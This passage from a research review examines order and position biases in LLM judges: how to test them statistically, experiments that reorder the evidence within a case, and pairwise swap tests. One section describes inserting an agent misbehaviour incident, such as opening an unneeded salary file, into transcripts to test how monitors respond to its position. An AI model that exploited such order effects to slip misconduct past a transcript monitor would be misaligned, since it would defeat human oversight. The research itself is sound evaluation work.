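extra disagreement = (p − q)²

A shift from 50% to 60% therefore adds only one percentage point of disagreement. In *JEV versus LLMs*, repeating identical requests changed 1.4% of choices. If that baseline applies to the first study, reversing the order added about 7.4 points. Order may have fully decided 7.4% of the pairs, or it may have shifted the probability by 27 points in all of them. To tell which, researchers have to run each order many times and compare the proportions for each pair.

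Experiments with one run per order are harder to interpret. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, asked models to choose the sounder of two designs for a machine-learning experiment, one of which had a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time overall, but right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. A judge with an independent 66% chance of being right on each run would be right in both orders for 44% of pairs, so the 43% figure alone doesn't show an order effect. The direction of the errors is better evidence, because when a model was right in only one order, it was often the order with the sound design first. Chance alone would split these cases evenly.

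A very high flip rate can rule out chance as the only cause, even without repeated runs. Randomness alone makes two runs disagree at most 67% of the time, even if the judge can declare a tie. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of reversed pairs, which is too many for chance alone to explain. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's rate of 25.3% could be partly or entirely due to chance.

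Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word, reduces the randomness but doesn't always remove it. In Yagubyan's experiment, the flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Miller advises against using temperature zero because it changes the quantity being measured. At that setting, the verdict flips if a judge's probability of a guilty verdict moves from 49% to 51%, but stays the same if it moves from 60% to 90%. Researchers should test a judge at the temperature its users will choose.

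### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an order gap of G at the 5% significance level. If every judgment is independent, the number they need in each order is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / G²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. In the experiment by Bessis and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated guilt from 1 to 10 with standard deviations of 2.0 to 2.5. With σ = 2.3 and G = 0.5, n is about 330, or 660 judgments in total. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many.

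Comparing the orders within each case reduces the number of judgments needed, because most of the spread comes from some defendants looking guiltier than others. The statistics that Bessis and colleagues report for GPT-4o imply a standard deviation of about 1 after accounting for the case. With σ = 1, the formula gives 63 judgments per order. Similarly, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models on a coding test with 164 problems and found that pairing the results by problem and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

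Extra runs of the same case are no substitute for more cases. If the true order gap varies between cases with a standard deviation of τ, and repeated scores vary with a standard deviation of s, then N cases with K runs per order give

variance of the average gap = τ²/N + 2s²/(N × K)

More runs reduce only the second term. If we assume τ = 1 and use Yagubyan's s = 0.6, detecting a gap of 0.5 takes about 54 cases with one run per order, or 36 cases with five. Bessis and colleagues used six cases. With the same τ, their experiment could not reliably detect an average gap below about 1.1 points in the wider population of cases, however many runs it included. Their 720 trials per condition can still measure the gap in those six cases precisely.

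Treating repeats as independent cases makes the results look far more certain than they are. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) had 13 repeats per task. Results within a task were similar, which inflated the variance by a factor of 2.4 to 12.4, so at the upper end 13 repeats gave little more information than one.

For verdicts, McNemar's test checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that the test's power depends on how many cases change. The smallest net effect it detects with 80% power is about 2.8 × √(d/N), where d is the share of cases that change and N is the total number of cases. If 10% of 400 verdicts flip, the smallest detectable net effect is about 4.4 percentage points. A judge that flips equally often in both directions will pass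 this test, so researchers should also report the flip rate.

### Reordering a real transcript

Most events in a transcript depend on earlier ones, so researchers should list the dependencies before reordering any events. An event depends on an earlier one if it uses the earlier event's output, refers to it or would mean something different without it. Researchers can swap two events only if neither depends on the other, directly or through other events.

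Independent episodes are the easiest to reorder. If an agent handles twelve unrelated support requests, researchers can shuffle the requests and keep the messages within each in their original order. They need to check for links between requests, such as shared files, a common budget or phrases like "as I did before". They also need to decide whether to rewrite the timestamps. Leaving them unchanged shows the judge a record that is out of sequence, while rewriting them changes the history. Either choice is acceptable if the question is whether the agent ever leaked a password, but not if the question is whether it became more careless, because the order of the episodes is then part of the evidence.

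Researchers can also insert one incident at different depths in an otherwise fixed transcript. For example, the agent might open a file of salaries that it doesn't need, close it and never mention it again. The control version has a harmless incident of the same length in the same place, such as opening a file that the task requires, so every version fills the same share of the context window. The incident must also be consistent with the rest of the transcript wherever it is placed. If the agent reports that it has opened only two files, moving the incident from after that report to before it would make the report a lie.

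Some material has no natural order. For example, an agent may run several searches at once and receive the results in whatever order they finish, or a case file may contain test reports, log extracts and reviewers' notes as separate attachments. Researchers can shuffle these items without changing the rest of the conversation, as long as no item refers to another by its position.

An inserted incident may stand out because it is artificial, and its effect may depend on the messages next to it. A test should therefore use several incidents in many transcripts. The sample size is the number of transcripts, however many positions the researchers try in each one.

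## Experiments that reorder the evidence in one case

The most direct test of these predictions is to give a model the same case with its evidence in different orders. Bessis and colleagues ran the fullest experiment of this kind. They also varied whether the model had to rate the defendant's guilt halfway through the case, so their results cover both step-by-step and end-of-sequence judgment. They could compare the models with people who had read the same cases.

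### Six criminal cases

Bessis and colleagues ran 720 trials with each model, choosing the case, the order of the evidence and the number of ratings at random for each trial. The model read the charges and both the incriminating and exonerating parts of the case, then rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half of the trials, it also gave a rating after the first part. The human ratings came from an earlier Polish study, in which 120 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople gave 715 final ratings.

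| Judge | Ratings per case | Average with incriminating part first | Average with incriminating part last | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | +1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | +1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | +0.60 |
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | +0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | +1.77 |

All six gaps are positive, which indicates a recency effect. Only GPT-5.2's gap with one rating is doubtful. Its standard error, calculated from the spread of the ratings, is about 0.25, so these averages alone don't show that the gap differs from zero.

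The halfway rating widened the gap for both models and for people, and the interaction between order and number of ratings was significant for each (p < 0.001 for both models, p = 0.004 for people). The table probably understates the widening for the models, because each combination of conditions happened to contain a slightly different mix of cases, and some defendants look much guiltier than others. The interaction tests adjust for the case, and their statistics imply that the halfway rating added about 1.0 points to GPT-4o's gap and 0.6 to GPT-5.2's, compared with 0.57 and 0.37 in the table.

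These cases are arguably complex, so Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts recency with or without a halfway rating. If people update as they read without being asked, asking for a halfway rating should change little. But the gap was wider with the halfway rating, which suggests that the AI models, like people, do only part of this updating unless asked.

GPT-4o also behaved in a way the model doesn't predict. Among people, giving a halfway rating moved the final rating toward whichever part came last, lowering it by 0.54 points when that part was exonerating and raising it by 0.39 when it was incriminating. GPT-4o's final rating rose in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. Anchoring on the first rating can't explain this either, because it would raise the final rating after an incriminating start but lower it after an exonerating one. Bessis and colleagues suggest replacing the halfway rating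 with a question unrelated to guilt, which would show whether answering twice is enough to produce the rise. GPT-5.2 showed little of this rise, with changes of −0.04 and +0.33 points.

They also tried three altered prompts, with another 720 trials for each model and prompt. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, another to take its time and reason carefully, and the third to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case. The prompt to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's average gap by 0.32 points, or about a fifth, and the other two had no significant effect on it. For GPT-5.2, only the prompt about justification had a significant effect, and it increased the average gap by 0.39 points, nearly doubling it.

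This is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, because every prompt still required the models to answer with only a number, so they could not write out the evidence on each side before rating it.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 hardly changed the average ratings. The averages at the two temperatures correlated at 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2. But these correlations mostly reflect the large differences between cases, so they could stay high even if the order gap changed somewhat.

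### A conflicting result

Cekinmez and colleagues found that the timing of the question produces positional biases in language models opposite to those in people, and that newer models have stronger biases than their predecessors. In the criminal cases, by contrast, the models had the same bias as people, and it was weaker in the newer model.

The results may conflict less than they seem to, because people tend to favour late evidence (recency) in complex tasks but often favour early evidence (primacy) in simple tasks with a single final judgment. A model that favoured late evidence in both would match people in the complex tasks and show the opposite bias in the simple ones.

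*On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) adapts an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who found in 1946 that people form a better impression of someone when the favourable adjectives in a description come first. Hämäläinen wrote 200 pairs of job candidate descriptions. Both descriptions in a pair had the same three favourable and three unfavourable adjectives, but one put the favourable ones first and the other put them last. Three models rated each description on its own, on a scale of 1 to 5.

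| Model | Higher rating with favourable adjectives last | Higher rating with favourable adjectives first | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 9.5% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59% | 1.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 5% | 77.5% |

All three models showed recency, whereas people show primacy on this task. GPT-4o had the least lopsided split (46 pairs to 19), but even that is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001 by a sign test). The belief-adjustment model predicts primacy for short, simple tasks, and this one had only six adjectives and one rating, so the prediction clearly failed.

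But the bias depended on the question's format. When GPT-4o saw both candidates together and had to choose one, it picked the candidate whose favourable adjectives came first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Gemini split evenly, and Claude refused to choose because the candidates were identical.

The choice of models could also explain part of the disagreement. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models short scenarios in which two reports supported different answers. They independently varied the timing of the reported events and the position of the reports in the text. The table shows how much text order changed the share of choices for one of the answers in the 300 most closely matched scenarios.

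| Model | Size of the text-order effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1.0 |

The effect shrank with each newer version of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it was much smaller in GPT-6 Sol than in GPT-5.4. This counts against a general rule that newer models have stronger order effects, although Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the timing of the question. Text order pushed Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B in opposite directions, even though they belong to the same family, so two studies could easily disagree about the direction of the effect because they tested different models.

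GPT-6 Sol's results show that a judge can use the order of events without being affected by the order of the text. Changing when the events happened altered its choices by 99.8 points, while moving the reports in the text altered them by 0.2. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest text-order effect of any model but answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled the matter, so a test that uses only cases with clear answers would not reveal its bias.

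### How the layout of the prompt can reverse the result

Any experiment that varies when a question is asked also changes the layout of the prompt. A question placed halfway through separates two pieces of evidence that would otherwise be next to each other. Part of the apparent effect of timing may therefore be due to layout.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, found that the order of conflicting sources can have a large effect on a model's answers. They gave six models an image or speech recording with a written description that contradicted it, and told the models to answer from the image or recording. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models followed this instruction more often when the image or recording came after the text, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. Text that was irrelevant to the question produced much smaller order effects,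 so the shift depended mainly on the conflict between the sources.

An earlier study had reported the opposite for one model, with images losing influence when they came last. That study swapped the image with a block containing both the text and the task instructions. Li and colleagues reproduced the result with a small Qwen model, which used the image 28.6 points less often when it came last. When they fixed the instructions in front of both sources and swapped only the image and the text, the model used the image 9.5 points more often when it came last. Changing the position of the instructions had shifted the order effect by 38.1 points and reversed its direction.

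This fits the architectural account's prediction about moving the instructions. Zhang and colleagues found another effect of layout, which the belief-adjustment model can't easily explain, when they appended irrelevant text to their scenarios. In a model that updates on evidence, irrelevant text has a rating of 0 and should change nothing. But it reduced the text-order effect from 41.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 26.7 to 11.7 in Qwen3.6-27B. When they restated the relevant facts instead, the effect fell further, to 6.6 and 3.3 points. Both additions increased the effect in Qwen3.5-9B.

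The recency effect that Li and colleagues found does not carry over reliably to written evidence. When they removed the image and swapped the order of a correct description and a false one, the effect ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points across six combinations of model and dataset. An AI judge that reads only text may therefore favour either the earlier or the later evidence.

The number of questions could matter too. Bessis and colleagues asked for one rating partway through, whereas other experiments ask after every piece of evidence. *BayesBench* (2026) adapts a classic task in which people see coloured chips drawn from one of two bags and estimate after each draw which bag they came from. Its results show that a model's intermediate beliefs can depart from Bayes' rule in ways that the accuracy of its final answer doesn't reveal. Researchers would have to test both kinds of timing on the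 same models and cases, with the instructions in a fixed place, to find out which of these explanations is right.

### Experiments that found primacy

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and paragraphs from web pages supporting each side. To test order effects, Naphade had each model answer a question without documents, then gave it one document that agreed with its answer and one that disagreed. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its answer when the agreeing document came first, and the other models tested also favoured the first document.

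This is primacy with mixed evidence and one final answer. Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts recency here, because the paragraphs averaged 384 words and so contained enough information to make the task complex by their definition. However, the primacy effect is small, and repetition had a larger effect. Paraphrases should add almost nothing by the Bayesian standard, but Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer in 69.8% of cases after reading paraphrases of a single opposing document, compared with 62.9% after reading distinct documents.

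Naphade also concluded that written reasoning doesn't correct such biases, because it changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But the average can't settle the question, because it would hide any effect that raised the probability for some answers and lowered it equally for others. The model also gave an answer before it reasoned, which may have encouraged it to defend that answer.

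The position test by Igoe and colleagues gives a better comparison of models with and without written reasoning. For 768 biological hypotheses, the researchers varied the position of one strong supporting result among neutral ones. The table shows the change in log-odds, in decibans, when the strong result came first instead of later. It also shows the probability a model would reach with the result first if it would have reached 50% with it later. Ibis0 is a version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained on this task.

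| Model | First minus later (decibans) | 95% confidence interval | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, single-number output | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
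| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

Four models showed primacy, two gave the result more weight when it came later, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect. Reasoning reduced the advantage of the first position by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and 0.45 in Ibis0. This removed most of the primacy in Qwen3, but in Ibis0 it replaced a small primacy effect with a slight preference for later evidence.

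These findings don't contradict the recency in the criminal cases. Under the contrast rule, recency requires mixed evidence. Here all the other results were neutral, so the rule predicts no order effect, or primacy if the judge's sensitivity declines. Naphade's finding is harder to reconcile with the criminal cases, because the documents did conflict.

Numerical data can also produce order effects. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper showed Llama, GPT and Qwen models points on an unknown curve, added one at a time, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve after each addition. The models' confidence fell at first and then recovered. It reached its lowest point earlier when the most informative points came first, and later when the least informative points did. In some sequences, Lei and Cooper inserted a point that contradicted the others, which sharply reduced accuracy. The models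 recovered least when the contradiction came late, with few supporting points still to follow. This resembles recency, although the experiment measured accuracy and confidence, not an order gap.

### Testing the contrast rule on patient records

The worked examples for the belief-adjustment model assumed that a judge is equally sensitive to evidence for and against a claim (α = β). Data from Zeng and Zhang (2026), *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, can test this assumption. Qwen3-8B estimated the risk that patients in intensive care would need mechanical ventilation within 24 hours. At 4,545 points in the patients' records, the researchers kept the patient's history and Qwen3-8B's previous estimate fixed, then introduced breathing measurements that were either worse or better, at three strengths.

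They also corrected for headroom, the room left on the scale for an estimate to move. An estimate of 90% can rise by only 10 points but can fall by 90. The correction divides each rise by the distance to 100% and each fall by the distance to 0%. These happen to be the same quantities that appear in the contrast rule:

rise / (1 − S) = β × rating of the worsening evidence

fall / S = α × size of the rating of the improving evidence

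If the two kinds of evidence are equally strong, the first quantity minus the second is therefore (β − α) times their strength. The last column of the table gives this difference.

| Strength of evidence | Average rise after worsening | Average fall after improvement | Difference after headroom correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points | −0.030 |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points | +0.061 |
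| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points | +0.158 |

For moderate and strong evidence, the model responded more to worsening than to improvement even after the correction, which suggests that β is greater than α. But if both were constant, the difference would have the same sign at every strength, and it changes from negative to positive. The contrast rule can fit this only if the model would not have rated the matched measurements as equally strong. That is possible because Zeng and Zhang matched the evidence clinically and didn't have the model rate each change alone.

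A second comparison is harder to explain with the rule. The rule already accounts for the starting estimate, so that estimate should have no effect after the correction. But with strong evidence, the difference was 0.324 for patients whose previous estimate was in the lowest of four bands, and 0.046, 0.036 and 0.067 in the higher bands. So Qwen3-8B responded especially strongly to worsening when its previous risk estimate was low.

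Bayes' rule doesn't predict this pattern either. Starting from 10%, likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 would move a Bayesian to 31% and 2.7%. After the headroom correction, that is a difference of −0.50, whereas the model's difference in the lowest band was well above zero.

Zeng and Zhang varied the direction of the evidence, not its order, so they didn't measure an order gap. Unequal sensitivities would change the size of the gap that the contrast rule predicts, but not its direction. In the earlier example with ratings of +0.6 and −0.6, halving α would reduce the gap from +0.36 to +0.18, which is still a recency effect.

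Zeng and Zhang also tested how a model's previous estimate affects its next one, which bears on judges that keep a running score. They held the current evidence fixed and changed only the previous estimate shown to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points. On average, about 30% of a change in one estimate carried over to the next, so about 9% of an early error would remain after two steps. Seeing the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%, though some carry-over could be useful if the previous estimate preserved information about the patient's earlier condition.

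*Sequential base-rate neglect*, in which each update keeps only a share δ of the previous log-odds, may describe language models better than the contrast rule does. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a rule of the same form from models' responses to single messages. Suppose δ is 0.8, the starting belief is 50%, and two messages have likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4. Belief ends at 57% if the favourable message comes last and 43% if it comes first, a gap of 14 percentage points. Halving the strength of both messages would roughly halve this gap, whereas under the contrast rule it would cut the gap to a quarter.

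### How the predictions have fared

The experiments cover short cases much better than long ones.

| Prediction | Theory | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Recency in short, mixed cases with running scores | Belief adjustment | Supported by both GPT models in the criminal cases |
| Only a small gap in those cases | Architectural | Supported by GPT-5.2 (0.60 points), contradicted by GPT-4o (1.80) |
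| Primacy in simple, mixed cases with one final verdict | Belief adjustment | Contradicted by three models that rated lists of adjectives |
| Recency in complex, mixed cases with one final verdict | Belief adjustment | Supported by GPT-4o in the criminal cases, contradicted by the models that read conflicting documents |
| Same direction with running scores and a final verdict | Architectural | Supported by GPT-4o, unclear for GPT-5.2 |
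| No order effect for one-sided evidence with running scores | Belief adjustment | Untested |
| Primacy or no effect for one-sided evidence with a final verdict | Belief adjustment | Supported by five of seven models that judged biological hypotheses, contradicted by two |
| More influence at both ends for one-sided evidence | Architectural | Supported by at least one of those seven models with a final verdict, untested with running scores |
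| The same response to evidence from any starting belief, after correcting for headroom | Belief adjustment | Contradicted by Qwen3-8B |
| Gap falls to a quarter when the evidence is half as strong | Belief adjustment | Untested |
| Larger gap when evidence comes in blocks than when it alternates | Belief adjustment | Untested |
| Moving the instructions changes the gap | Architectural | Supported by one small vision model |
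| A smaller U-shape within each section of text | Architectural | Untested |
| A push toward primacy in long cases | Belief adjustment | Untested |
| Recency when a long case nearly fills the context window | Architectural | Untested for judgments |

The trials with two ratings in the criminal cases could provide a first test of the contrast rule's formula for the gap, p × n, without any new judgments. The ratings first have to be converted to a scale from 0 to 1. When the exonerating part comes last, n is the drop from the halfway rating to the final rating, divided by the halfway rating. When the incriminating part comes last, p is the rise from the halfway rating to the final rating, divided by the distance from the halfway rating to 1. For each case, the product of p and n should equal the observed gap. GPT-4o's average gap of 1.80 points is 0.20 on this scale, so if p and n were equal,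 each would have to be about 0.45.

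## The order of candidates in side-by-side comparisons

Most research on order effects in AI judges changes the order of competing answers rather than the order of evidence about one case. Researchers have a pairwise judge choose the better of two answers, then swap the answers and run it again. If the judge picks the same slot both times, it has chosen by position rather than by answer.

A simple model separates the two influences. Let d be the judge's log-odds for answer X over answer Y on their content alone, and let β be the bonus it gives to the first slot. Then

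log-odds of choosing X = d + β if X comes first, and d − β if X comes second

d is half the sum of the log-odds that the judge chooses X when X comes first and when it comes second, and β is half the difference. With d = 0.5 and β = 1, the judge chooses X 82% of the time when X comes first and 38% of the time when it comes second. With d = 3 and the same β, the figures are 98% and 88%. The same bias therefore changes many verdicts when the candidates are close and few when the judge strongly prefers one.

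If an analysis ignores position, a judge with position bias seems less sensitive to quality than it is. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking models from side-by-side comparisons, corrects for this. In the model above, β = 1 would make a judge look about 21% less sensitive to small differences between answers.

### From MT-Bench to current judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the problem widely known. In its experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote two similar answers to each opening question in MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended conversations, and three judges compared each pair in both orders.

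| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Some of Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first slot was a preference for a label. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it favoured the second slot more often than the first. Verdicts were also more consistent when the quality gap was larger, as the model predicts. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

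Later judges vary widely in how often they favour the first answer. In the experiment that repeated each comparison 50 times, Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions (p = 0.024) and GPT-4.1-mini on 17 (p = 0.46). Even the GPT-4o-mini result is uncertain, because that model had written the first answer in every pair and may have been favouring its own work.

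*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench with their built-in reasoning switched off. It measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from 50%, in either direction. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most repeatable judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal this bias, because a judge that always picks the first slot gives the same result every time.

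The newest judges are much less sensitive to order on ordinary pairs. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how often swapping the answers in 439 pairs changed a judge's verdict, then subtracted how often repeating the same prompt changed it. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for five judges from 2026 (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B) and at least 21 for two judges from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o).

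The bias can return when developers adapt a model for judging. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which output a probability for each option without writing text. All eight showed position bias of up to 24 verdicts in 100, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. Two of them are retrained versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly showed the bias before retraining. The retraining, the format of the request or the lack of a written explanation could be responsible, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. In about a fifth of pairs, swapping the answers moved a typical model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict. Counting changed verdicts doesn't capture these shifts, which would matter if a developer used the probability as a reward.

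Many judges show more bias on difficult material. In Norman and colleagues' experiment, the median share of verdicts that changed after a swap was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed a smaller share of their verdicts on the harder questions.

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 pairs of mathematical proofs, each with one correct proof and one flawed one. The proofs are mostly in Lean, a formal language that software can check, so the right answer isn't a matter of taste. The table gives the accuracy of five judges with the proofs in each order.

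| Judge | Correct proof first | Correct proof second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 53.4% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 33.2% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in writing proofs, chose the first proof about 95% of the time when it was correct and about 90% of the time when it was flawed, so correctness hardly affected its choice. Claude Opus 4.5 was right only when the correct proof came first in 25% of pairs, and only when it came second in 10%. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. All five judges are older than the models that did well in Lukassen and colleagues' test, so current models may be less affected by order on proofs too.

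Position can affect verdicts more often than an average across judges suggests. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve judges in several languages, showing them each pair of candidates in both orders. The judges chose whichever candidate came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. The average bias was two to three times as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French.

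### Why the direction changes

The quality gap between two answers affects how often position decides the verdict, and their overall quality can affect which position the judge favours. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between résumés and between paint colours for a child's room, in four tiers of quality. The models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The tier at which the preference switched varied. With résumés, for example, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first option only in the top tier, while Llama 3 8B did so in the top two.

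Unequal attention to the two options can produce this reversal, but a fixed bonus for one slot can't. Yin and colleagues suggest that the models compare each option with an implicit standard from their training data. Suppose that a judge also gives the first option full weight and the second only 80%. If both options are 2 points above the standard, they count as 2 and 1.6, so the first wins. If both are 2 points below it, they count as −2 and −1.6, so the second wins. The judge's choices look like primacy in the first case and recency in the second, even though it gives the first option more weight in both.

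The idea of unequal weights also fits some of the results with three options. If the middle option gets the least weight, it should win when all three are poor. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour in the second-lowest tier, and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 83% of the time in the lowest tier. But Llama 3 8B never favoured the middle, so unequal weights are at best part of the explanation. Nobody has tested them directly.

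The effect of answer quality on position bias might also explain why the same judge can favour different slots on different tasks. GPT-4o-mini seemed to favour the first slot when the answers were good, with average scores above 9 out of 10. When *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a set of news summaries, it chose the second slot in both orders in 273 comparisons and the first slot in both orders in 27. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 794 for the second slot and 1 for the first. Other differences between the tasks could be responsible, and *JEV versus LLMs* also attributes a change in the favoured slot between its two studies to the questions.

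### Breaking ties or distorting preferences

A judge with no preference still has to pick an answer if the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Always picking the first one in these cases does little harm to any single comparison. Position is a more serious problem if the judge does prefer one answer and the order overrides that preference.

At temperature zero, a judge whose bias toward the first option outweighs its preference looks the same as an indifferent one. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first, so it always picks the first option. If a higher temperature makes the first option's value vary by up to 0.4 in either direction, the judge picks option a 62.5% of the time when a comes first, and option b 87.5% of the time when b comes first. Over equal numbers of trials in each order, it picks option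 b 62.5% of the time, which reveals its preference.

They call a preference robust if the same option wins in both orders at temperature zero. It is fragile if the winner depends on position at temperature zero but one option wins more than half of the balanced trials at temperature 1. If neither option wins more than half, the judge is indifferent.

In the colour experiment, position decided at least 98% of choices at temperature zero for every model and tier. At temperature 1, a significant preference appeared in 8 of the 12 combinations, so in those cases position had overridden a real preference at temperature zero. The researchers deliberately chose pairs in which neither option consistently won, so the experiment doesn't show how often position helps a clearly worse option. *FormalRewardBench* provides better evidence that the harm can be serious, because changing the order of the proofs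 turned correct verdicts into wrong ones.

High flip rates can help identify judges that ignore content. A judge that picks the first answer with probability q, regardless of content, gives conflicting verdicts in q² + (1 − q)² of swapped pairs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) estimates q at about 0.88 for a Gemma model, which implies conflicts in 79% of pairs. If ties aren't allowed, random noise alone can't cause conflicts in more than 50% of pairs. The Llama and Qwen judges in the same experiment were below that limit, so either noise or a mild position bias could explain their flip rates.

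### What written reasoning does

Reasoning before the verdict usually makes pairwise judges more consistent. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with their thinking mode on and off. Turning it on raised average consistency from 83–91% to 91–94% across several biases, including position but excluding the bias toward long answers. *EigenBench* (2025) had five small models reflect on the responses in a separate step before comparing them, which reduced almost every measure of bias.

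Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found a drawback by looking at the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. For each pair, they measured how much the probability the judge assigned to one answer changed when the order was swapped. They averaged these changes and also their squares, which give more weight to large disagreements. These are the results for GPT-4o on MT-Bench.

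| Prompt | Average gap | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then verdict | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| Verdict only | 0.132 | 0.056 |

The two averages would be equal if every gap were either 0 or 1. They were nearly equal when GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, so about one pair in ten reversed almost completely and the rest hardly moved. Without an explanation, the probabilities moved more on average, but complete reversals were rarer. Once a model has written an argument for answer A, it gives A a probability near 1, even if the choice was close when it started writing.

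This is compatible with the gains in consistency, since reasoning can reduce the number of reversals while making the judge more confident in those that remain. The experiment also used only one explanation per order. Some reversals may have occurred because the reasoning took a different course, and averaging over several explanations might have made them less extreme.

Removing the explanation doesn't always improve accuracy. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, removing it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 74.2% to 68.6%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that bias in OpenAI's gpt-oss models rose and fell irregularly as reasoning effort increased, although this was bias from the order of the score options, not of the candidates.

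### From candidate order to evidence order

A swap test changes the order of the answers but not the order of the content within each one. It can't detect a bias that distorts both answers in the same way.

Suppose a judge compares two agents' transcripts, each containing two pieces of evidence about the quality of the agent's work. Each piece is represented by a number, with positive numbers being favourable, and the judge gives the later piece in each transcript half its proper weight.

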